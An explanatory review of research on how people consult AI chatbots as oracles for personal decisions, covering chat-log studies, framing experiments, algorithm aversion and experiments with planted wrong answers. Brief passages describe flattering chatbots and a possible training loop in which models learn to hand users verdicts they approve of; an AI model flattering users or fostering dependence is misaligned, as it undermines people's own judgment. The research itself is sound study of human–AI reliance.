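The share of personal messages is the right measure of how people handle personal questions, and it clearly rose. There is no clear evidence that these people's overall use of AI became more oracle-like. But the number of verdicts they asked for more than doubled each year, and if verdicts do harm, that number may matter more than either share.

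Some of the rise may come from the classifier or from how the donors were selected. Of the roles the researchers describe, requests for interpretation rose fastest, with an odds ratio of 1.76 a year, but Gemini assigned that role too freely. If the donors wrote more about their relationships, Gemini could have counted a change of topic as a change in how they asked. All the donors were regular personal users of AI in 2026, so the study leaves out anyone who once asked a chatbot about their life, disliked the answer and stopped. The models also improved a great deal over those four years, and people may have asked for more decisions because they had learned that the replies were good.

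The donors made more than four times as many oracle requests about work and learning as about relationships and social life, which doesn't fit the stereotype of lovelorn people consulting an oracle. Oracle requests made up nearly the same share of messages on both topics (14.7% and 14.8%, respectively), but the donors wrote far more about work and learning.

Their reasons for turning to AI were also mundane. Asked to select why they brought personal questions to it, 81% of the donors said it was available when they needed it, 65% that it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% that it felt less judgmental. Something this convenient would be popular even with people who thought it no wiser than their friends, whereas Delphi, which took questions on nine days a year, had to rely more on its reputation.

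### Do people know they are doing it?

Before the donors saw any results, Cheng and colleagues asked them which of the eight roles they had used AI for in the past six months, and how often. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common uses, that person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. People also tended to overrank non-oracle roles, often putting one near the top when they had rarely used it. As a group, the donors ranked Decision-maker third when it was actually first, and Deliberator second when it was actually second to last.

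People may well prefer to remember that they did their own thinking, but the survey's wording could also have produced some of this gap. The survey described the Deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment". Its description of the Decision-maker role, "Decide what I should do", is narrower and less flattering. A person who had looked up reviews of two washing machines could truthfully choose Deliberator, whereas Gemini would have treated the same messages as factual questions and left them out.

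The donors then saw charts of their own use, with examples from their messages, and 92% agreed that the analysis accurately reflected how they used AI. The Barnum effect weakens this confirmation, because people readily accept personal assessments that look systematic, as a report from a university's software does. However, the charts were more specific than a horoscope, and the donors could compare them with messages they had written.

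About two-thirds expressed surprise. One already knew that they often asked AI for verdicts, "but not 66% of the time!" Another "felt a little gross". One attributed the habit to self-doubt, and another asked AI for decisions mainly under stress and went back to working things out alone when life calmed down. That last pattern is easy to miss in a yearly average, but suggests that some people consult AI as an oracle when a decision is hardest and a bad answer could harm them most.

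When the researchers asked the 52 people for one change they would make, 19 said they meant to use AI less as an oracle. Sixteen of these wanted to change how they made decisions, for instance by following their instincts, and three wanted to change how they wrote to the AI. Seven people wanted to use AI for more things, and six planned no change. When asked about their use of AI in general, 25 thought it was about right, 23 thought they used it more than they would like, and 4 thought they used it less than they would like.

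The researchers tried not to suggest that oracle use was bad, and beforehand they asked only about the benefits of AI. But the charts labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few adults would be proud to score highly on the first. No one checked whether the 19 changed their behaviour. Participants gave more moderate answers when asked how they would like an AI to respond to personal questions: 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

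### Does the AI's behaviour invite it?

The logs can't show why people ask for verdicts, because the users, models and topics all changed at the same time. Cheng and colleagues also reanalysed a three-week trial, originally designed to study sycophancy, that randomly assigned 1,015 participants to different kinds of chatbot. The random assignment makes it possible to isolate the effect of one possible cause, the kind of chatbot a person uses.

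The flattering and challenging chatbots both received slightly more oracle requests than the balanced one (about 5.5% of messages against 4.4%). The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about one extra request per hundred messages. People's expectation of hearing what they want can't be the whole explanation, because the challenging chatbot received more requests too. The flattering and challenging chatbots also gave more oracular replies than the balanced one. Perhaps an AI that gives an opinion, whether welcome or not, leads people to ask for another. The trial can't confirm this, since the chatbots differed in other ways too.

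The effect would be more worrying if it grew with time, but the researchers found no significant difference between the three chatbots' trends in oracle requests over the three weeks (p = 0.99). Requests to the flattering chatbot increased significantly and requests to the other two did not, but a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Three weeks may also be too short for such a habit to form.

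Users may also reward the behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors that Cheng and colleagues cite, analysed real-world conversations with AI. It found that users can give higher approval ratings to exchanges it classes as disempowering, such as those in which the AI writes, word for word, a personal message involving the user's values. Since developers use people's ratings to train models, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a loop could form in which users approve of verdicts, models learn to give more of them, and users then ask for more. The trial supports one link in this loop, finding that the AI's behaviour has a weak effect on what users ask. Nobody has yet followed the same users and models for long enough to see whether the whole loop operates.

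## Does the way an AI is described change how far people trust it?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of oracle framing, though one would be easy to design. Researchers could tell one group that a chatbot is an all-knowing oracle, tell another that the same chatbot is an ordinary program, and compare how often each group accepts its answers. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. The closest studies compare the effects of describing an AI as an expert or a toddler, as caring or manipulative, or as a companion or a tool.

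The researchers assigned these descriptions at random, so the experiments can isolate their effect. But most of the experiments measure how much people say they trust an AI or whether they say they would use it again, and few measure whether people accept what it tells them.

### The toddler and the travel executive

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 140 Americans planned a trip from Montreal with help from a chatbot. Four groups first read a description comparing the bot to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A fifth group read no comparison. The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, who searched a list of flights and hotels and typed neutral replies without knowing which description the participant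 had read. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment, after the man behind the screen in Baum's novel.

The comparison shifted people's expectations in one direction and their later opinions in the opposite direction. All scores below use five-point scales.

| Measure | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease and usefulness, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
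| Ease and usefulness, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Participants and workers used similar kinds of words whatever the description, so the difference in ratings seems to come from expectations rather than from the bot serving one group worse.

Khadpe and colleagues explain the result with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. Whenever a participant asked about something outside the list, the worker apologised for not knowing, which is more disappointing from a bot described as a travel executive than from one described as a toddler. A rival account, assimilation theory, holds that people tend to perceive what they expect, so a grand description should improve their opinion. The results for competence fit contrast theory,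 but those for warmth fit assimilation theory better, since participants were more willing to cooperate with a bot described in warm terms and talked to it for about four minutes longer.

"Disappointment" is a slightly misleading word here, because even people who expected an expert rated the bot higher afterwards than they had predicted, by about half a point on average. Those who expected a toddler or teenager raised their rating by an average of 1.6 points. The grand description mainly made the pleasant surprise smaller. It might do more harm to a system that fell well short of it, but the experiment didn't include one.

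A second experiment, with 120 people, used five descriptions of the bot, ranging from toddler to trained professional. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the professional. Most of the benefit came from the toddler description, and with only 20 people per description, the differences among the others could easily be chance. People may simply have found it charming that a bot described as a toddler could book flights.

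Companies still have a good reason to boast, because grand descriptions attract customers. When Khadpe and colleagues showed the original four descriptions to 80 new people who never used the bot, interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for the competent descriptions and 1.50 for the others. But a grand description also gives customers a higher standard to judge the product by, and Sam Altman's "PhD-level expert" sets a higher standard than any description in this study.

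The experiment measured neither trust nor whether people took advice, so it can't show that grand descriptions reduce over-trust. Its participants could also see when the bot failed to find a hotel, whereas someone who asks an AI whether her partner will leave her may have nothing to compare the answer with for months. In that case contrast can't correct her expectations, and assimilation may have more influence. This is conjecture, but a study of mental health chatbots offers some support for it.

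### A caring machine and a manipulative one

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, tested descriptions that users could not easily check. They asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being and a third that it would try to deceive them. About half of each group talked to a chatbot that used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

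According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the people told the chatbot was caring believed it, and 79% of the neutral group believed it had no motives. Only 44% of those warned about manipulation believed the warning.

People who used the GPT-3 chatbot rated its trustworthiness at an average of 5.13 out of 7 in the caring group, 4.59 in the neutral group and 3.81 in the manipulative group. The caring and manipulative groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The caring and neutral groups differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations, but this comparison is more relevant to advertising, where the alternative to praise is a plain description. The caring group also thought the chatbot gave more effective mental health advice (4.52, against 3.65 in the neutral group), although both groups used the same underlying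 program.

The descriptions made no difference with ELIZA. Trustworthiness ratings averaged about 2 in all three groups, and participants strongly agreed that the program often failed to make sense. A description can therefore influence people's opinion of a system that talks well enough to fit it, but not of one that obviously fails. Current models talk far better than GPT-3, so descriptions could have more influence now, or people may know chatbots too well to be swayed by an introduction.

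MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people who think an AI is caring write to it more warmly, which makes its replies warmer. The data support the negative version of this loop better. When people thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative as the conversation went on. When people thought it was caring, their messages didn't become more positive, and its replies became more positive on only one of the two measures of tone. These comparisons group people by what they concluded about the chatbot rather than by what the researchers told them, so a conversation that was going badly could have led people to think the chatbot was manipulative.

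Two other early studies found that people can respond to a description of an AI when no AI exists. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants were told that an AI would choose word puzzles to suit them, but no AI did. The description raised their expectations and their ratings of their own performance, but had no significant effect on how many errors they made. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants worked faster and better when they believed that an AI was helping them, even after the researchers had told them to expect poor performance from it.

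### Human-like and machine-like wording

Critics of AI marketing often object to words such as "thinks", "knows" and "decides" because they believe human-like language makes people trust machines too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people and 16 imaginary products, including a legal adviser and a skin-diagnosis app. They paired the products and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each. Participants read the human-like description of one product in a pair and the plain description of the other, then chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use.

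They chose the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), a difference consistent with chance. The split was almost the same when the question was which product would give its users better output.

Words about knowing and thinking are the most relevant to oracles. In the first of two rounds, people chose descriptions with such words 56.5% of the time. In the second, Inie and colleagues used these words for different products, and the figure fell to 49.8%. The original products, recommendation systems and personal assistants, still did somewhat better when described with another kind of human-like language. The first-round advantage probably had more to do with the products than with the words.

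The method has two weaknesses. Participants had to choose a product, so a person who would trust neither a self-driving lorry nor a self-driving bus still counted as trusting one of them. Some participants explained that they distrusted both products and had picked the less dangerous one. Participants also could not try the products.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a later study by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion without using a forced choice. Participants answered a survey before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the text stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The survey covered 13 outcomes, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and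 whether AI will match human doctors.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results, to distinguish evidence of no effect from insufficient data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. With 718 people in the four main groups, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

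Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers became much more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The Bayes factor for the change in views on AI's impact was about 147,000 in favour of an effect. A single reading session can therefore change opinions, but what a text reports about AI seems to matter more than whether it uses human-like verbs.

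This experiment is useful evidence about wording but a weak test of oracle framing. Both versions of the passage about language models described their "runaway success" and added that nobody fully understands them. Success and mystery are important to the oracle archetype, and the experiment kept both constant. It also measured opinions about AI in general, so it can't show how far someone would trust a particular answer.

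There is some evidence that impersonal language increases trust. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Some versions of the article stressed progress and others risks. The versions also differed in whether they described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neutral terms.

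Readers then rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale. The table shows the estimated differences in trust compared with the group that read about risks in neutral terms, for someone with average experience of AI.

| Article | Neutral wording | Human-like wording | Machine-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed risks | 0 (baseline) | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Stressed progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

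When the article stressed risks, machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point, and human-like wording had a smaller, less certain effect. When the article stressed progress, machine-like wording added nothing. Either optimism or technical language seems to have been enough on its own, perhaps because each reassured the same worried readers.

Silva Luna and colleagues attribute part of the effect of machine-like wording to the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that treats a source as accurate and impartial because it is a machine. The idea resembles Boyer's theory that people trust a diviner's answer more when it seems to come from a process the diviner doesn't control. The heuristic also suggests that campaigns against human-like language could have the unwanted effect of increasing some readers' trust in a chatbot, for example if writers replace "the chatbot thinks" with "the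 system calculates".

### After people start using the system

In the second German experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and the labour shortage that focused on either progress or risk, and then asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Half of them used a chatbot called Kai, which had a picture of a person and wrote warmly. The others used one called InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and wrote concisely.

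Neither the article nor the chatbot's design had a reliable direct effect on trust. Trust was 0.11 points higher with the article that stressed progress and 0.15 points lower with the human-like design, but both differences could be due to chance. The human-like chatbot, Kai, did make people feel a stronger personal connection, by 0.54 points. The progress article also made people slightly less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but this indirect effect raised trust by only about 0.05 points.

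Descriptions may stop mattering once people can judge a system for themselves. But the two German experiments also differed in topic, and the articles in the second were about AI in general, so they contained little about the chatbot readers were going to use. In both experiments, people who already liked, understood and used AI trusted it more, and these differences were larger than the effects of the descriptions.

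In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) studied both stated trust and behaviour. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos, or none. One video explained how LLMs predict the next word, another presented them as tools for everyday tasks, and the third as companions that could connect with people.

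The companion video led people to credit LLMs with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. Its viewers' ratings averaged 2.76 out of 7 across 40 capacities, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Yet they trusted LLMs' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77), and the remaining two groups fell in between. So people can come to see more of a mind in a machine without trusting its answers more. Trust may have been higher after the tool video because it showed LLMs doing useful work.

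Nine months later, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 new participants and showed some of them the same videos, while a control group again saw none. Everyone then answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. For example, one answer included the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was completely banned.

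| Video | Share of final answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences are well within what chance would produce. The videos had changed people's ideas about LLMs, as they had in the first study, but made no overall difference to how often people went along with an LLM.

The machine video did make people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Those who had watched the video agreed 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. Knowing that the program predicts words may have made them quicker to treat a contradiction as a fault. It didn't make them more suspicious of consistent answers, which they accepted 87% of the time even though half of those were wrong too.

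Experience with Theta also weakened some effects of the videos. People who rated LLMs' thinking abilities after the questions gave lower scores than people who rated them beforehand, but only if they had watched the tool or companion video. In the companion group, the average was 5.83 before the task and 5.41 after it. This fits the idea that the effect of a flattering description fades with use. However, Theta's error rate over the eight questions was higher than most people encounter when they start using a current chatbot.

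### An AI partner or a human one

Cheng and colleagues compared the simplest description of an AI, the label "AI", with the label "human". In August 2026, 520 Americans each chose a real decision they were unsure about, such as one about work or a relationship, and wrote an opening message before they knew anything about who they would be talking to. They then talked for six to eight turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers presented as either an AI or another participant.

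| Measure | Partner labelled AI | Partner labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that were oracle requests | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Share that asked the partner to make a decision | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| People who made at least one oracle request | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| People who made two or more | 38.3% | 20.5% |

The label alone may not explain these gaps, because the "human" was a model instructed to play a person, and its messages arrived after a delay. For instance, people would be more likely to ask for a decision from an assistant that ends its reply by offering to help them choose than from a supposed stranger who mentions having a similar problem.

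Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by looking only at each participant's second message, which followed a single reply. Oracle requests made up 16.9% of these messages when the partner was labeled AI and 7.9% when the partner was labeled human. A long conversation can't explain this gap, but the single reply might. A better-controlled experiment would show both groups identical replies and change only the label.

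Even that experiment would compare an AI with a stranger who had signed up for the same online study. People may be much less willing to ask a stranger what to do with their lives than to ask a career adviser or an old friend, so part of the gap could reflect how little authority the "human" had. The experiment would also measure whether people ask for a verdict, not whether they follow it.

Among participants who talked to a partner labelled AI, those who had earlier compared AI to something warm were more likely to make an oracle request. Each standard deviation of warmth was associated with 55% higher odds of making at least one. This is a correlation, and people who already enjoy confiding in AI may choose warmer metaphors. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people consult AI mainly because it seems cold and impartial. Khadpe and colleagues assigned warmth at random and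 found that it made people talk to the bot for longer. Warmth may therefore encourage people to ask more of an AI, whether or not they trust its answers more.

### Stated trust and behaviour

The main experiments divide as follows.

| Study | What people reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | Less willing to keep using a bot described as an expert | Talked for longer to a bot described as warm |
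| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | More trust in a "caring" chatbot than in a "manipulative" one | Wrote more negatively over time if they thought it was manipulative |
| Inie and colleagues | No overall preference for human-like descriptions | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | Little or no effect of human-like wording on opinions | No clear difference in how human-like their own descriptions of AI were |
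| Silva Luna and colleagues | More trust after some articles, but no direct effect after a chat | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | More trust after the tool video than after the companion video | No overall change in agreement with the AI |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not the main outcome | More oracle requests to the partner labelled AI, with differently instructed models |

Only Chen and colleagues recorded whether people accepted an AI's answers, and they found that the way it was described had no overall effect. Their questions were factual and the stakes were low, so the result may not apply to a decision about a marriage. The description was also of LLMs in general, and a claim about the particular system someone is using could have more influence.

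A specific claim about accuracy does seem to matter. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts and tried to work out who was the real John or Jane Doe, with advice from an AI. Some got a poor adviser and relied on it too much, partly because they expected AI to be good at this. When the researchers disclosed that it had been right in only one case out of five, participants' performance recovered. The researchers had taken care not to encourage trust and called the system simply "the AI", so the high expectations came from the participants themselves, as they did in the group that heard no comparison in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment. If people already expect a great deal from anything called AI, a grander name may not raise their expectations much.

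People also relied less on an AI writing assistant when it was described to them beforehand as having particular values (*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, 2026). One possible reason is that a source with its own values no longer seems disinterested, and Keane and Tewari consider disinterestedness an important part of an oracle's authority.

Changing how much people trust an AI may not change how much they use it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They thought experts were better sources of knowledge but found AI socially easier to approach. This may not hold for people other than students. But a humbler description wouldn't make a chatbot harder to approach, so it could lower people's stated trust without changing how many questions they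 ask.

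## Do people follow AI answers that are wrong?

People often follow wrong answers from an AI, but they also ignore many right ones. Well before ChatGPT, psychologists were arguing about which mistake was more common when people used forecasts from statistical formulas.

### Aversion and appreciation

Reviews going back to 1954 found that formulas generally predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human experts did, yet people often preferred a human forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether this is partly because people give up on a formula once they see it make a mistake.

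In the first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They had to predict the class percentile real applicants had gone on to reach, and chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both or did neither.

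The model's predictions missed by about 23 percentile points on average, and the participants' by about 27. But people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in it averaged 2.49 out of 5 if they had seen only the model's predictions, compared with 3.04 for people who had seen no predictions. Seeing their own larger errors didn't clearly reduce their confidence in themselves. Three more experiments showed the same pattern, including one in which people chose between the model and a stranger.

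People also expected far too much of the model. When the task was to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, while human forecasters got about 2. They seem to have misjudged the difficulty of the task as well as the model's ability, so the oracle archetype may explain only part of their high expectations of the model.

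Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation*. Across six experiments, ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In one task, people estimated someone's weight and then received advice. According to Mimikama's *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from a computer and 30% if they thought it came from a human. Someone who guessed 70 kg and was advised 80 kg would therefore end up at 74.5 kg with the computer and 73 kg with the human.

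This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in human forecasters until they saw it make mistakes. People seem to favour the machine at first and lose faith when they see its errors. Chatbot users seldom get a correct answer to compare with each reply, so they have fewer occasions to lose faith.

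*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, tries to explain the mixed results with data from 163 studies and 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the matter calls for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives forecasting stock trends as an example. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations in studies that met both conditions, and favoured humans by 0.50 in the rest.

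The chat histories that Cheng and colleagues collected contained thousands of requests for advice about relationships or what to do in life, although by this account people should be especially reluctant to ask AI about these subjects. Perhaps chatbots now seem personal enough because they respond to the details of a person's situation, or perhaps their convenience outweighs a preference for human advice.

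Attitudes toward AI also seem to be changing. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined two decades of experiments and found a slight aversion to AI on average (0.21 standard deviations). The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost vanished in the most recent years. But how much people like AI advice doesn't determine whether they notice its errors, so researchers have to plant errors in the advice to find out.

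### Planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people follow a chatbot's errors on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 is the tempting answer. In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles. About a third had no help, and the rest could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

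| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, whether or not they consulted it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure exaggerates how far the chatbot led people astray. They consulted it on only about half the questions, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42 of every 100 questions where the chatbot was set to give one. The wrong answer was also the one people tend to reach by themselves, so many of those who followed it would presumably have made the same mistake alone. People answered 14 fewer questions per 100 correctly with a chatbot that was wrong than with no chatbot.

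The same experiment shows people using AI too little. When the chatbot was right, 29% of their answers were still wrong, although the correct one was a click away. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a separate study in which people also made less use of good advice than they could have. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, even a chatbot that was wrong about half the time slightly improved people's accuracy, from 46% without it to about 51% with it. Their confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%, and didn't fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

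In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%). This suggests they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires, rather than just more suspicious. Since they received both payment and feedback, either could be the reason.

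Feedback had a worse effect in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, where it led people to abandon a model that outperformed them. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who learns that a chatbot can be wrong about puzzles can work through the next puzzle herself, but she can't work out an applicant's exact percentile, so she can only decide whether to trust the model in general.

"Surrender" also describes a state of mind that the experiments didn't observe directly. They would record the same result for a person who found the explanation convincing and a person who deferred to the chatbot.

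People who trusted AI more followed its errors more often, which is the best sign that attitudes to the source mattered. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who see AI as an oracle would presumably score high on trust, but so would people who had merely found it useful. Participants also completed the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot could have influenced their scores.

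### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't study. In these experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

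The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the questions wrong. The three stronger models they tried often got them right, but all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong.

The table shows how often people withheld an answer, by saying they didn't know or leaving the question blank, when no money was at stake.

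| Experiment | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: the same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: the same, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

People with access to the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Yet they were more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI. Only the second experiment measured confidence.

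Most worryingly, people with the AI gave about 18 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than people without it. Some of them must have dropped an answer they knew, or stopped trying to remember one they could have recalled. If the AI had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, those who knew an answer would have kept it, and the two groups would have scored about the same.

It is harder to say whether the participants were wrong to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation because the advice was wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions an AI would get wrong. Someone who doesn't know what colour the turtle is has a reason to answer if a system she has usually found reliable gives her a definite answer.

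The experiments with money make this clearer. A correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing. If a person's chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

Answering has a positive expected payoff whenever the chance of being right is more than one half. With money at stake, people who had the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. Treated as a probability, that confidence makes answering seem worth about 4.7 cents. Most of them were therefore right to answer, given how confident they were. Their mistake was being so confident, which this experiment measured as over-trust, though a user asking the same AI ordinary questions might have been right to trust it that much.

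Even these small stakes made people more careful. In the second experiment, they asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and got 17% right instead of 10%. But in the three experiments with money, people with AI still said "I don't know" only 2% to 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% without AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants didn't ask the AI anything. Its answer appeared beside the question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results, and people still stopped admitting ignorance. The effect doesn't seem to require people to seek out a source they revere, as visitors to Delphi did. The experiments also can't show that it requires an AI, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person.

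### What makes a wrong answer convincing?

An AI's answer might convince people because it is fluent, sounds sure, closely fits their question or is the only answer they see, or because of their beliefs about machines. The experiments on "I don't know" combined all of these. Marcoccia and colleagues emphasise fluency, but they didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones. They list trust and people's feeling that they have less to lose by committing to an answer as other possible reasons.

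In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration gap, the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence in them. They recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, showed people the answer and an explanation without that probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In their illustrative example, the model assigns its answer a 46% probability and the person gives it 95%.

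To score both the models and the people, Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were correct:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / N) · |conf_m − acc_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, conf_m is the group's average confidence, and acc_m is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose a woman gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 36 of them (60%) are right. She gives another 40 a 50% chance, and 18 of them (45%) are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so her confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

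People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, but people's confidence was higher for it only about 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would identify the right answer 50% of the time.

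The overconfidence partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A user accustomed to better performance would overrate the models on such a set. The models are also old, and the newest is a version of GPT-4o. Users' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is more likely to persist than their overconfidence, because it depends on what they can see rather than on how often the model is right.

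In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the explanations sounded, opening them with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The wording made a large difference to people's confidence, so they do listen when an AI expresses doubt. The researchers also varied the length. The shortest explanations gave only an answer and a level of certainty, in about nine words, while the long ones from GPT-3.5 ran to about 115.

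Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the extra reasons, so the length itself may have impressed them. A physicist reading about colliding carts could have used those reasons to catch a mistake, but a reader without that knowledge finds a long wrong explanation more persuasive than a short one.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They trusted the model too much on average, but overruling it still lowered their accuracy because they couldn't tell when to do so.

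### Friendly machines and single answers

Beliefs about machines can raise or lower people's trust in them. The machine heuristic leads people to treat a machine as accurate and impartial. It also has a negative version, in which people assume that machines are mechanical, can't detect emotions and are bad at subjective judgments.

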